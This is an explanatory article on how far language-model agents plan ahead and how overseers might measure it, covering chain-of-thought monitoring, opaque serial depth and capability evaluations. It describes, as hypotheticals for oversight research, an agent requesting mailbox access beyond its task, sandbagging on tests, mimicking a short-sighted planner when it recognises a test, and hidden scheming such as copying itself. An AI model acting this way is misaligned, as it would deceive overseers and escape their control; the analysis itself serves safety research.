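# How far ahead language-model agents plan, and whether overseers can tell

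## What a planning horizon is and why overseers want to know it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network over its input, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the surrounding program adds to the input before running the network again. During a forward pass, each layer computes a long list of numbers at every token position. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, it can do only a limited number of computations in sequence before it produces a token.

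Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Once one forward pass has written a result there, every later pass can read it. A language-model agent is such a model joined to software that lets it act. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a set format, and the software carries it out (a flight search, say, or a payment) and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches its token budget, the limit on how much text it may generate or read. The budget affects how much an agent can think through. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on a board game at two effort settings. At the higher setting, the model spent more tokens on reasoning, considered more possible lines of play and won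 more games.

Planning means choosing a present action by working out its later consequences. The planning horizon, in the textbook definition of *Agent Design Space*, is how far into the future an agent looks when it decides what to do. An agent with a horizon of $k$ steps picks the action $a_0$ that begins the best sequence of $k$ actions:

$$a_0^* = \arg\max_{a_0}\ \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r(s_i, a_i)$$

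Here $s_i$ is the situation after $i$ actions and $r$ is the score for taking an action in that situation. With $k = 1$, the sum has one term and the agent takes the action that scores best right now. This is the extreme case of a myopic agent, one that chooses by near consequences and gives little or no weight to later ones.

Researchers who study the insides of language models often use "planning" in a weaker sense. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning, which happens in a model's activations rather than in its written output. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept, and that representation must also shape the text in between so that the later word fits. A model that writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant" next meets both conditions, even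 if it never compared "accountant" with any alternative. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats comparing alternative continuations as a separate property, to be measured alongside the horizon. This seems right, since an agent can prepare for one future without having chosen it over another.

### Five horizons in one trip

Suppose a traveller asks an agent in January to book a June trip to Lisbon, Rome and Vienna for at most €900. The agent must make seven bookings in this order: the flight to Lisbon, a hotel there, the flight to Rome, a hotel there, the flight to Vienna, a hotel there, and the flight home. The first flight costs €80 on Friday and €120 on Saturday. The length of each stay is fixed, so leaving on Friday puts the first Vienna night on the last day of a trade fair, when the hotel charges €150 extra. The whole trip therefore costs €870 with the Saturday flight but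 €980 with the Friday flight, which is over the limit.

The question "How far ahead does this agent plan?" has at least five answers. The values below are invented, with the current booking counted as step one.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Latent horizon | Steps ahead the model can work out without writing them down | Two: with no reasoning text, it gets as far as the dates of the Lisbon hotel |
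| Written horizon | Steps ahead that its chain of thought describes | Seven: its notes run through to the flight home |
| Decision horizon | The furthest step ahead whose consideration changes what the agent does | One: it buys the Friday ticket because that ticket is cheaper |
| Goal horizon | How far in the future the outcomes lie that it acts to bring about | Five months, if it acts for the sake of the trip; minutes, if it acts to collect seven confirmation numbers |
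| Task horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate | One hour at 50%: it completes half of the jobs that take a human travel agent an hour |

An agent with a written horizon of seven and a decision horizon of one notes the Vienna surcharge in its reasoning and then buys the ticket that triggers it. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their board game. The models' reasoning described positions several moves deep, but a formula that ignored everything past the first move predicted their choices best. The reverse mismatch is also possible. An agent might write nothing and still pick Saturday because its activations carried the calculation through to Vienna.

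Latent and written horizons also differ because writing out the steps helps models plan further ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a path-finding puzzle in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre and the model must name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. With its reasoning text switched off, GPT-5.4 beat chance on puzzles that needed up to seven steps of lookahead. Models that the researchers had trained to write out the steps solved puzzles that needed twenty, the most they tested.

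The goal horizon is measured in calendar time, and it can be unrelated to how many steps ahead the agent plans. *Agent Design Space* contrasts a dog, which plausibly does not act for goals a few months off, with a person who works hard now to get a holiday next year. An agent that buys the last Saturday seat in January to have a good week in June has a goal horizon of five months, but it may have thought only one step ahead. Conversely, a chess program can search twenty moves ahead in a game that ends within a minute.

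The task horizon is the easiest of the five to misread, because the length of the tasks an agent can finish doesn't establish how far ahead it looked while finishing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the task horizon across models. It describes an agent's record over many tasks, not how the agent chose its actions. The seven bookings might take a human an hour, but even a very short-sighted agent could complete them if the airline allows free cancellation. It would buy the Friday ticket, discover the overspend at the sixth booking, and go back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) moves directly from tasks that take more time to tasks that need longer-term planning. The two probably go together on average, since long tasks contain more opportunities for an early choice to spoil a later one.

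### Why an overseer cares

An overseer is a person or another AI system that checks what an agent is doing and steps in when necessary. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, among other things. It can often spot the first two in a single step, but a strategy extends over many steps, so knowing how far ahead the agent plans can help a monitor catch it.

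An agent that scores only its next step cannot give up something now for a gain later. In the trip example, it will always take €80 over €120, because it never considers the €150 in Vienna. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects performance. A model (Llama 3.1 8B in the default setup) answered questions by moving link by link through a graph of facts that always contained a path to the answer. Some links were "myopic traps", which score well immediately but lead somewhere useless. When the agent took the best-scoring link at each step, it often fell into a trap on its first move. Keeping several candidate paths open did not fix this, but simulating a little of what would follow each link made the traps much less frequent. The methods performed equally well when the first move was forced to be correct, and all of them failed when it was forced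 into a trap.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any amount $M$, there is an environment in which the step-by-step chooser earns nothing and the best policy earns at least $M$. They then treat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a step-by-step chooser, an assumption the proof does not establish. A chain of thought can contain lookahead, and experiments are needed to tell whether that lookahead guides the choice.

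A second qualification is that training can give an agent habits that serve distant outcomes, even if it looks only one step ahead when it acts. For example, an agent that has booked thousands of trips in training, with a penalty for each overspend, might learn to avoid the cheapest first flight without computing anything about Vienna.

A longer decision horizon is clearly good for the traveller, but it worries overseers because it also lets an agent invest in things nobody asked for. At the second booking, for example, the agent might request permanent access to the traveller's mailbox "to receive confirmations". The request takes a little time and is common practice, and a reviewer who looked at that action alone would probably approve it. The reviewer could not tell from the action whether the agent wanted the access for some later use. The extra €40 for the Saturday flight poses a milder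 version of the same problem, because a reviewer who sees only that purchase cannot tell whether the agent was planning carefully, made a mistake, or favoured one airline without the traveller's authorisation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that any AI plan to take control of humanity would be complex and take a long time to carry out, which makes AIs capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and they would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones. Some researchers would rather keep horizons short by design, so that an agent never starts a project whose benefits come only after a set number of steps (*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, 2021). The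 European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities that may create systemic risk.

These arguments describe what a long horizon would make possible. They give no evidence that any particular agent has used one against its users. A short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since an agent that plans only one step ahead can still delete the wrong files. A reliably short horizon would rule out a narrower class of harm, in which the agent itself works out a series of innocent-looking steps toward a distant end.

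### Observed, reported and inferred horizons

According to UK AISI, developers now oversee models by monitoring their actions, reading their chains of thought, running behavioural tests and probing their internal activations. Some of these methods provide more direct evidence of a model's planning horizon than others.

An overseer with the complete chain of thought can observe the written horizon by counting the bookings the chain mentions. But the complete chain is not always available. Chen and colleagues could analyse the reasoning of only 14 of the 27 models in their tournament, because the companies behind the proprietary models release summaries that leave out intermediate steps. An overseer who reads such a summary, or asks the agent how far ahead it planned, gets a report by the agent or its developer, which may not match the reasoning itself.

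The decision horizon always has to be inferred. If Vienna influenced the choice of flight, the agent would have chosen differently had it not considered Vienna, and a single run can't show that. Someone has to vary the surcharge, or cut the relevant passage out of the reasoning, and see whether the purchase changes. Latent horizons also have to be inferred, and the measure depends on the method. Xu and colleagues infer theirs from correct answers to puzzles that have no known shortcut. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) instead tries to predict a model's next eight tokens from its hidden states. The five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. That paper also uses the term "latent horizon", but for foresight about the model's own upcoming text, so its figure of two does not contradict the figure of seven in the path-finding puzzle.

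Goal horizons are even harder to identify, because an agent whose goal is a good trip and an agent whose goal is to collect seven confirmation numbers will make the same bookings until something happens that serves one goal but not the other.

Because overseers have to infer so much, they want to read as much of the reasoning as they can. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions. Researchers dispute how long this advantage will last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are already weakening.

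### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose testers give the agent a few hundred trips like this one, and it picks Saturday whenever the sixth booking carries a surcharge and Friday whenever they remove the surcharge. Its decision horizon then reaches at least six bookings under those conditions. This is a lower bound, since the horizon might reach much further on a longer trip.

Now suppose the agent picks Friday every time. It may be unable to plan as far ahead as Vienna, but there are other possible explanations. The token budget may have run out before the agent got to the sixth booking. The agent may have the ability but need a better prompt to show it, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Or it may have done badly on purpose, which they call sandbagging.

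A failed test can understate how far ahead a model plans. Xu and colleagues found that language models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some six-, seven- and eight-step ones without further training, but models trained directly on those longer puzzles never did better than guessing. The direct training results alone would have suggested a ceiling of five steps. The researchers therefore present GPT-5.4's seven steps as a lower bound. They could not fine-tune that model (train it further on the puzzles), and in every model where they could compare the two methods, fine-tuning did at least as well as showing a few examples in the prompt. The seven-step figure also means only that the model did detectably better than chance, which is far from reliable.

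A safety claim usually needs an upper bound on what an agent can do. To argue that an agent is safe because it cannot carry out a fifty-step scheme without writing it down, a developer has to show that it can't manage fifty steps, and knowing that it can manage seven doesn't help. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one meant to produce an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. To get this bound, a developer typically specifies the risk, constructs a similar task that is safe to run, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations within the current paradigm can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

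The disagreement is largely about the third and fourth of Redwood's steps. An upper bound from testing is only as reliable as the assumption that the testers got the model's best performance and that deployment will not bring out more. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption fails for sufficiently capable long-term planners, because testing is unlikely to uncover their dangerous tendencies, so they want a ban instead of a test. The EU code keeps the tests and includes measures meant to make the assumption more credible. Developers who sign it commit to minimising both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for instance by adjusting run-time computation, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning. They also agree to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to activations, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

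Measures like these narrow the gap between what a model did in a test and what it could do, though nobody knows by how much. The network's architecture could also provide a bound, because a fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive computations the model can do per token, regardless of how hard it tries or how skilled the tester is.

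## How finite computation limits lookahead

An agent that plans in writing pays for every future it compares. Suppose it has $b$ options at each step and wants to examine every possible sequence of $d$ steps. The first step leads to $b$ situations, each of those leads to $b$ more, and the full tree contains

$$N = b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

situations, or nodes. If the agent spends 50 tokens on each node, enough for a sentence or two, the costs are as follows.

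| Options per step | Depth | Nodes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 930 | 46,500 |
| 30 | 3 | 27,930 | 1,396,500 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,092 | 54,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 9,840 | 492,000 |

Each extra level of lookahead multiplies the number of tokens needed by roughly $b$, the number of options per step. An agent with thirty options per step therefore needs about thirty times as many tokens to look three steps ahead as to look two. Pruning adds much more depth than a larger token allowance does. If the agent discards all but three options at each step, it can reach depth six with only 17% more tokens than it needed to reach depth two with all thirty.

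The agent must choose what to discard before it has looked ahead. An agent booking the trip to Lisbon, Rome and Vienna might keep only the three cheapest outbound flights. If the Saturday flight is the fourth cheapest, no later calculation about Vienna can restore it. Breadth also has value of its own. In the board game that Chen and colleagues studied, breadth predicted a model's win rate, but depth did not.

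Describing one future takes far fewer tokens than comparing many. One line through all seven bookings takes 350 tokens, while a full comparison with three options at each booking takes about 164,000. A written plan covering seven bookings is therefore weak evidence that the agent compared options seven steps ahead. The 164,000 figure is a worst case, because different routes often lead to the same situation, and an agent that notices this has to work out what follows only once.

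### Sequential work in a forward pass

Planning in activations uses no tokens, but it is limited by the model's number of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer works on every token position at once. At each position, a layer reads the previous layer's activations from that position and earlier ones. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of work before it produces a token, and a longer prompt increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds.

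In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 passes in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes the limit on a single pass to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at massive scale, and argues that any model trained at that scale will probably have similar limits.

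Sixty rounds can cover more than sixty steps of lookahead. On a map where every place has one road out, a network could work out in one round where two steps lead from every place. By joining pairs of those results, it could cover four steps in the next round and 1,024 steps after ten. But as the problem grows, any fixed number of rounds eventually becomes too few. Complexity theory describes which problems a network with this limit can't solve.

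*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power on inputs of length $n$ depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
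| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise, and possibly somewhat more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

One simple planning problem is to decide whether a traveller can get from A to B using a given list of one-way flights. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, no transformer can do this correctly for networks of every size if it writes no tokens before answering, or only logarithmically many. A quadratic number of tokens is enough. In their proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer, writing one token for each step the computer takes.

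The impossibility results assume that certain complexity classes are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume slightly idealised versions of attention and normalisation, two standard parts of a transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of moderate size can reach on it. If the chain is replaced with filler tokens or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained, because extra tokens add sequential depth only if they carry results forward.

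Their main test resembles tracking five cups through a list of shuffles and naming the final arrangement, with 60 possible answers. In theory, a model that doesn't write intermediate steps can do no better than guess on long lists, though this limit holds only if the complexity classes differ as theorists expect. Small transformers trained to write the arrangement after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those written steps. Models trained without the steps did well only on short lists, and adding layers changed the length at which their accuracy collapsed.

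### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes the argument about layers quantitative. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. The researchers calculate this depth by breaking the network into elementary operations that take at most two inputs, then finding the longest path between one interpretable step and the next. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, has a depth of ten, because adding them in pairs halves how many remain at each step.

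Strictly, a computation's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound on the depth, which is the kind of bound a safety claim requires.

The bounds for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the input length adds only 20 to the larger figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran an automated calculator on an example mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. It gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. They used only 512 tokens for the mixture model and the maximum length for Gemma, but by their formula this difference accounts for little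 of the gap.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, allow a wider range of elementary operations and get 1,954 for the smallest Gemma model. Figures calculated under different rules are therefore not comparable. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activations of width $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens, their approximation is

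$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

The number of layers affects depth most, because depth grows only logarithmically with width and input length. No open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000 under these rules. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if past trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

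These figures count elementary operations, not planning steps. Nobody knows how many operations a model uses to imagine one more booking, so a depth of 1,954 can't be converted into a latent horizon. Some of the depth also has nothing to do with planning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about 12,200 of the total comes from repeatedly normalising 16 numbers, a process with no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

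The measure is more useful for comparing architectures, where the differences can be very large. In the table below, the looped entry follows Sheffield and colleagues, and the others follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues. $D$ is the width of the activations, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

| Architecture | How results get back to early layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Through written tokens only | Grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
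| Recurrent network | A hidden state passes from each token to the next | Grows as $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Looped transformer | Activations go through the layers $k$ times per token | $k$ times one pass |
| Latent chain of thought | The last layer's activations take the place of a written token | One pass times the number of latent steps |
| Opaque memory | Stored activations carry over from one query to the next | No limit set by $L$, $T$ or $D$ |

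Some recurrent designs have less depth than the table suggests. Mamba's recurrence is simple enough to compute in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues give it only a moderately higher depth than a comparable transformer.

### Looping activations through the layers

A looped transformer feeds the activations from a stack of layers back into the bottom of the stack and runs the same layers again before it writes a token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, with half the layer weights to store. This could suit planning especially well, because in the path-finding puzzles of Xu and colleagues, looking one step further takes one more repetition of the same computation, which a loop provides.

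The theoretical limit still holds if the number of loops is fixed, because $k$ times a fixed depth is still a fixed depth, though the model can handle larger problems before it fails. The limit no longer holds if the model can run more loops on harder problems. Four loops would raise the Gemma figure from 1,954 to about 7,800, which is well within the range of existing open-weight models. A latent chain of 1,000 steps would raise it to about 2 million.

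One variation on looping increases depth much more. Transformers cache intermediate results from earlier tokens for later tokens to read, and each layer normally reads only the results stored for its own level. If the early loops can read what the late loops stored for previous tokens, results can pass from the top of the network to the bottom without becoming text, and depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues note reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be looped. They also note a statement from the company's chief scientist that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

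### What the bounds establish

The valuable result for an overseer is that if a task needs more sequential work than a single pass allows, a standard transformer must do some of that work through the tokens it writes. Planning in general seems to be such a task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of planning, in which actions lead to new situations with known probabilities and rewards. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem cannot solve them.

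The impossibility theorems apply to the hardest cases. He and colleagues point out that a fixed-depth circuit can fail a task in the worst case and still get all but a vanishing fraction of inputs right. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish the length at which a particular model will fail. A model might still be able to work out a fifty-step scheme in a simple environment in one forward pass.

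Sheffield and colleagues argue that the plans overseers fear most, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, seem to need a lot of sequential thinking. This is plausible, since a schemer would have to develop a strategy and revise it. But nobody has worked out how much depth such plans require, so no theorem covers them. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous actions are difficult without long hidden reasoning, but accept that some are not.

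We also can't infer from the bounds what a trained model computes. Xu and colleagues cite small transformers that learned at least 15 steps of latent lookahead from a mix of easy and hard puzzles, while models trained on puzzles of one fixed depth learned about five. Capacity alone can't explain that gap. A model may never learn a computation that its architecture permits, so a large opaque depth shows only that long hidden plans are possible.

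A chain of thought may be necessary for a task and still be unreadable. Under the theorems of He and colleagues, the chain's tokens must carry the computation, whether or not a human can follow the text. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain as a readable step even if training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate depth before training begins. A model with low opaque depth could therefore still produce reasoning that an overseer cannot understand.

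He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, which lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. These models clearly relied on what they had written. Since the benchmarks' ceilings are unknown, the experiment doesn't show that every transformer would have to rely on its chain of thought.

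### Why a good planner may stop early

Even an agent with plenty of computation left may do better to stop looking ahead, because its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a seven-step prediction is entirely right 70% of the time and a twenty-step prediction 36% of the time.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a planner with an imperfect model of its environment can collect more reward by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it is judged on. The planner estimates the environment from data, then acts as if the estimate were exact. It multiplies rewards $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so its horizon $H$ is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

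The explanation is overfitting, as happens when a statistical model has too much freedom for the amount of data. With $\gamma = 0$, the planner takes the best immediate reward, so errors about what follows cannot affect its choice. As $\gamma$ rises, more strategies could be optimal, depending on how the environment behaves, so it becomes more likely that one of them looks best only because of a quirk in the data.

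Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss. If the true horizon is $H_{\text{true}}$ and the largest possible reward per step is 1, their bound in terms of horizons is

$$\text{loss} \le (H_{\text{true}} - H) + 2H^2\varepsilon$$

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, which shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon. The error term $\varepsilon$ falls as data accumulates, but halving it takes four times as much data. It also rises with $H$, but using its largest value keeps the bound valid. The table below shows the bound for a true horizon of 20 steps, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

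| Planning horizon | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.025$ (4× data) | $\varepsilon = 0.0125$ (16× data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| 5 | **17.5** | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 20.0 | **15.0** | 12.5 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 20.0 | **10.0** |

The bound is loose, because it guarantees a loss of at most 17.5 when the planner cannot lose more than 20 in total. It is more useful for showing that the best horizon grows from 5 to 10 to 20 as the model improves.

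Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. They set the true discount factor at 0.99. For every amount of data they tried, the best discount factor for planning averaged well below 0.99, and it rose with more data.

They also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated futures. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Limited computation had the same effect here as limited data. Searching deeper spread the same number of simulations over more possible futures, so the planner estimated each one less accurately.

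When the model is accurate, the loss from a short horizon depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards, and of how one situation leads to the next, that limit this loss. In the trip example, free cancellation would presumably be such a feature, because it makes an early mistake cheap to undo.

Applying this to language-model agents takes some extrapolation, since they don't estimate a table of probabilities and then solve it, but the basic trade-off should carry over to the decision horizon. Setting aside the €900 limit, suppose the traveller's agent must decide whether to pay €40 more for the Saturday flight to avoid a €150 surcharge five bookings later. If each step of its forecast is 90% reliable, the surcharge prediction is right 59% of the time and the expected saving is €89, so Saturday is the better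 choice. At 75% per step, the expected saving drops to €36, which is less than the extra fare, so the agent has a good reason to buy the Friday ticket. If its forecasts improve, it may start choosing Saturday without any change in its goals or architecture.

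## What an agent's choices can and cannot reveal about its horizon

An agent that buys the Friday ticket may never have considered Vienna, may have considered it but distrusted its own forecast, or may not care about the €900 limit. All three agents make the same purchase, and observing more purchases might not tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The overseer wants to know the decision horizon, but each choice also depends on the agent's goals, its beliefs and how steeply it discounts later payoffs.

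### Four agents that make the same choice

Suppose an agent can take option A, which pays 1 now, or option B, which pays 3 after three steps. An agent that looks only two steps ahead takes A, because it never sees B's payoff. An agent that looks much further ahead may also take A. If its discount factor is 0.6, it values B at 3 × 0.216 ≈ 0.65, which is less than 1.

Raising B's payoff to 10 separates these two agents. The discounting agent now values B at 2.16 and switches to it, while the short-sighted agent stays with A. But a far-sighted agent that does not value B's payoff will also stay with A. Testers can separate that agent from the short-sighted one by moving B's payoff to one step away, where the short-sighted agent can see it and will choose B.

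| Agent | B pays 3 after three steps | B pays 10 after three steps | B pays 10 after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | A | A | B |
| Looks far ahead, discount factor 0.6 | A | B | B |
| Looks far ahead, indifferent to B's payoff | A | A | A |
| Looks far ahead, acts short-sighted when tested | A | A | B |

The first and last rows are identical. An agent that recognises the test can work out what a two-step planner would choose and make the same choices, so no further change to payoffs or delays will reveal its true horizon.

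For the other agents, testers can learn more by raising B's payoff until the agent prefers B to A, and repeating this at each delay. The table below includes hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of human impatience. The example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) divides a payoff $d$ steps away by $1 + d$.

| Delay of B's payoff | Switching point: looks two steps ahead, no discounting | Switching point: discount factor 0.6 | Switching point: hyperbolic |
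|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 1 | 2.78 | 3 |
| 3 steps | Never switches | 4.63 | 4 |
| 4 steps | Never switches | 7.72 | 5 |

A jump from 1 to "never" would be good evidence of a cut-off at two steps, but testers can't observe "never" because they have to stop raising the payoff at some point. An agent that refuses 1,000 after three steps might still be looking that far ahead, with a discount factor below 0.1.

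Beliefs cause a similar problem. An agent that doesn't discount, but thinks B has a 40% chance of falling through at each step, switches at the same points as the agent with a discount factor of 0.6. To tell the two agents apart, testers would have to change what the agent believes, for instance by giving it a guarantee it can check that B won't fall through.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

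In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation therefore still can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem.

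Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are almost that short. One is a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed behaviour. Another is a greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. A realistic account of an agent's aims and biases would probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in an explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite.

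The greedy explanation matters most for measuring horizons, because a greedy planner has a horizon of one. However far ahead an agent plans, the greedy explanation fits all its choices and is about as simple as any other. For example, if the traveller's agent buys the Saturday ticket whenever there is a surcharge for Vienna, the greedy explanation is that it likes Saturday tickets in exactly those cases.

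Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the simplicity argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and describe their results as semi-formal.

The greedy explanation also still requires lookahead, because something had to work out which purchases get a reward of 1. Training could have done this for a fixed set of trips, but if the agent responds correctly to surcharges it has never encountered, its reward function must itself compute the consequences. An overseer can reasonably count that as planning, but this is a decision about what to count, which the agent's choices don't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

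### Adding environments and discount factors

Researchers can make progress by assuming that they know how the agent plans. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what it can recover from an agent that plans well but chooses with some randomness. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, the rewards that fit are

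$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the amount of randomness, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. The function $v$ gives the long-run value of being in each situation, and the observer may choose it freely. With ten situations and two actions, for example, there are 20 unknown rewards, but the behaviour supplies only ten independent numbers, which leaves the observer free to choose the ten values of $v$.

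The formula holds for every discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1. At $\gamma = 0$, the last term disappears and the agent cares only about its immediate reward. Behaviour in one environment is therefore consistent with both a completely myopic agent and a patient one, even if we exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners. According to Cao and colleagues, many existing methods for inferring rewards rely on the unstated assumption that the agent is myopic.

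More observations can remove the freedom in $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors generally determines those rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments also works. Each of the two observations is consistent with many possible long-run values, but both must imply the same rewards, and usually only one combination does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a tester can design any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

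These results show how to infer an agent's goals when its way of planning is known, but an overseer has to infer both its goals and how it plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) find that when the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits or exactly one does, and that one may be false. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small range of discount factors fitted, so the observer could often recover both the factors and the rewards.

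Inferring horizons by comparing agents' choices requires several agents that share a goal but differ in horizon. An overseer might try running one model at several effort settings, assuming that the settings change how far ahead it looks but not its goals. A developer can't simply use the discount factor set in training as a measure of the agent's horizon, because the trained agent may not follow it.

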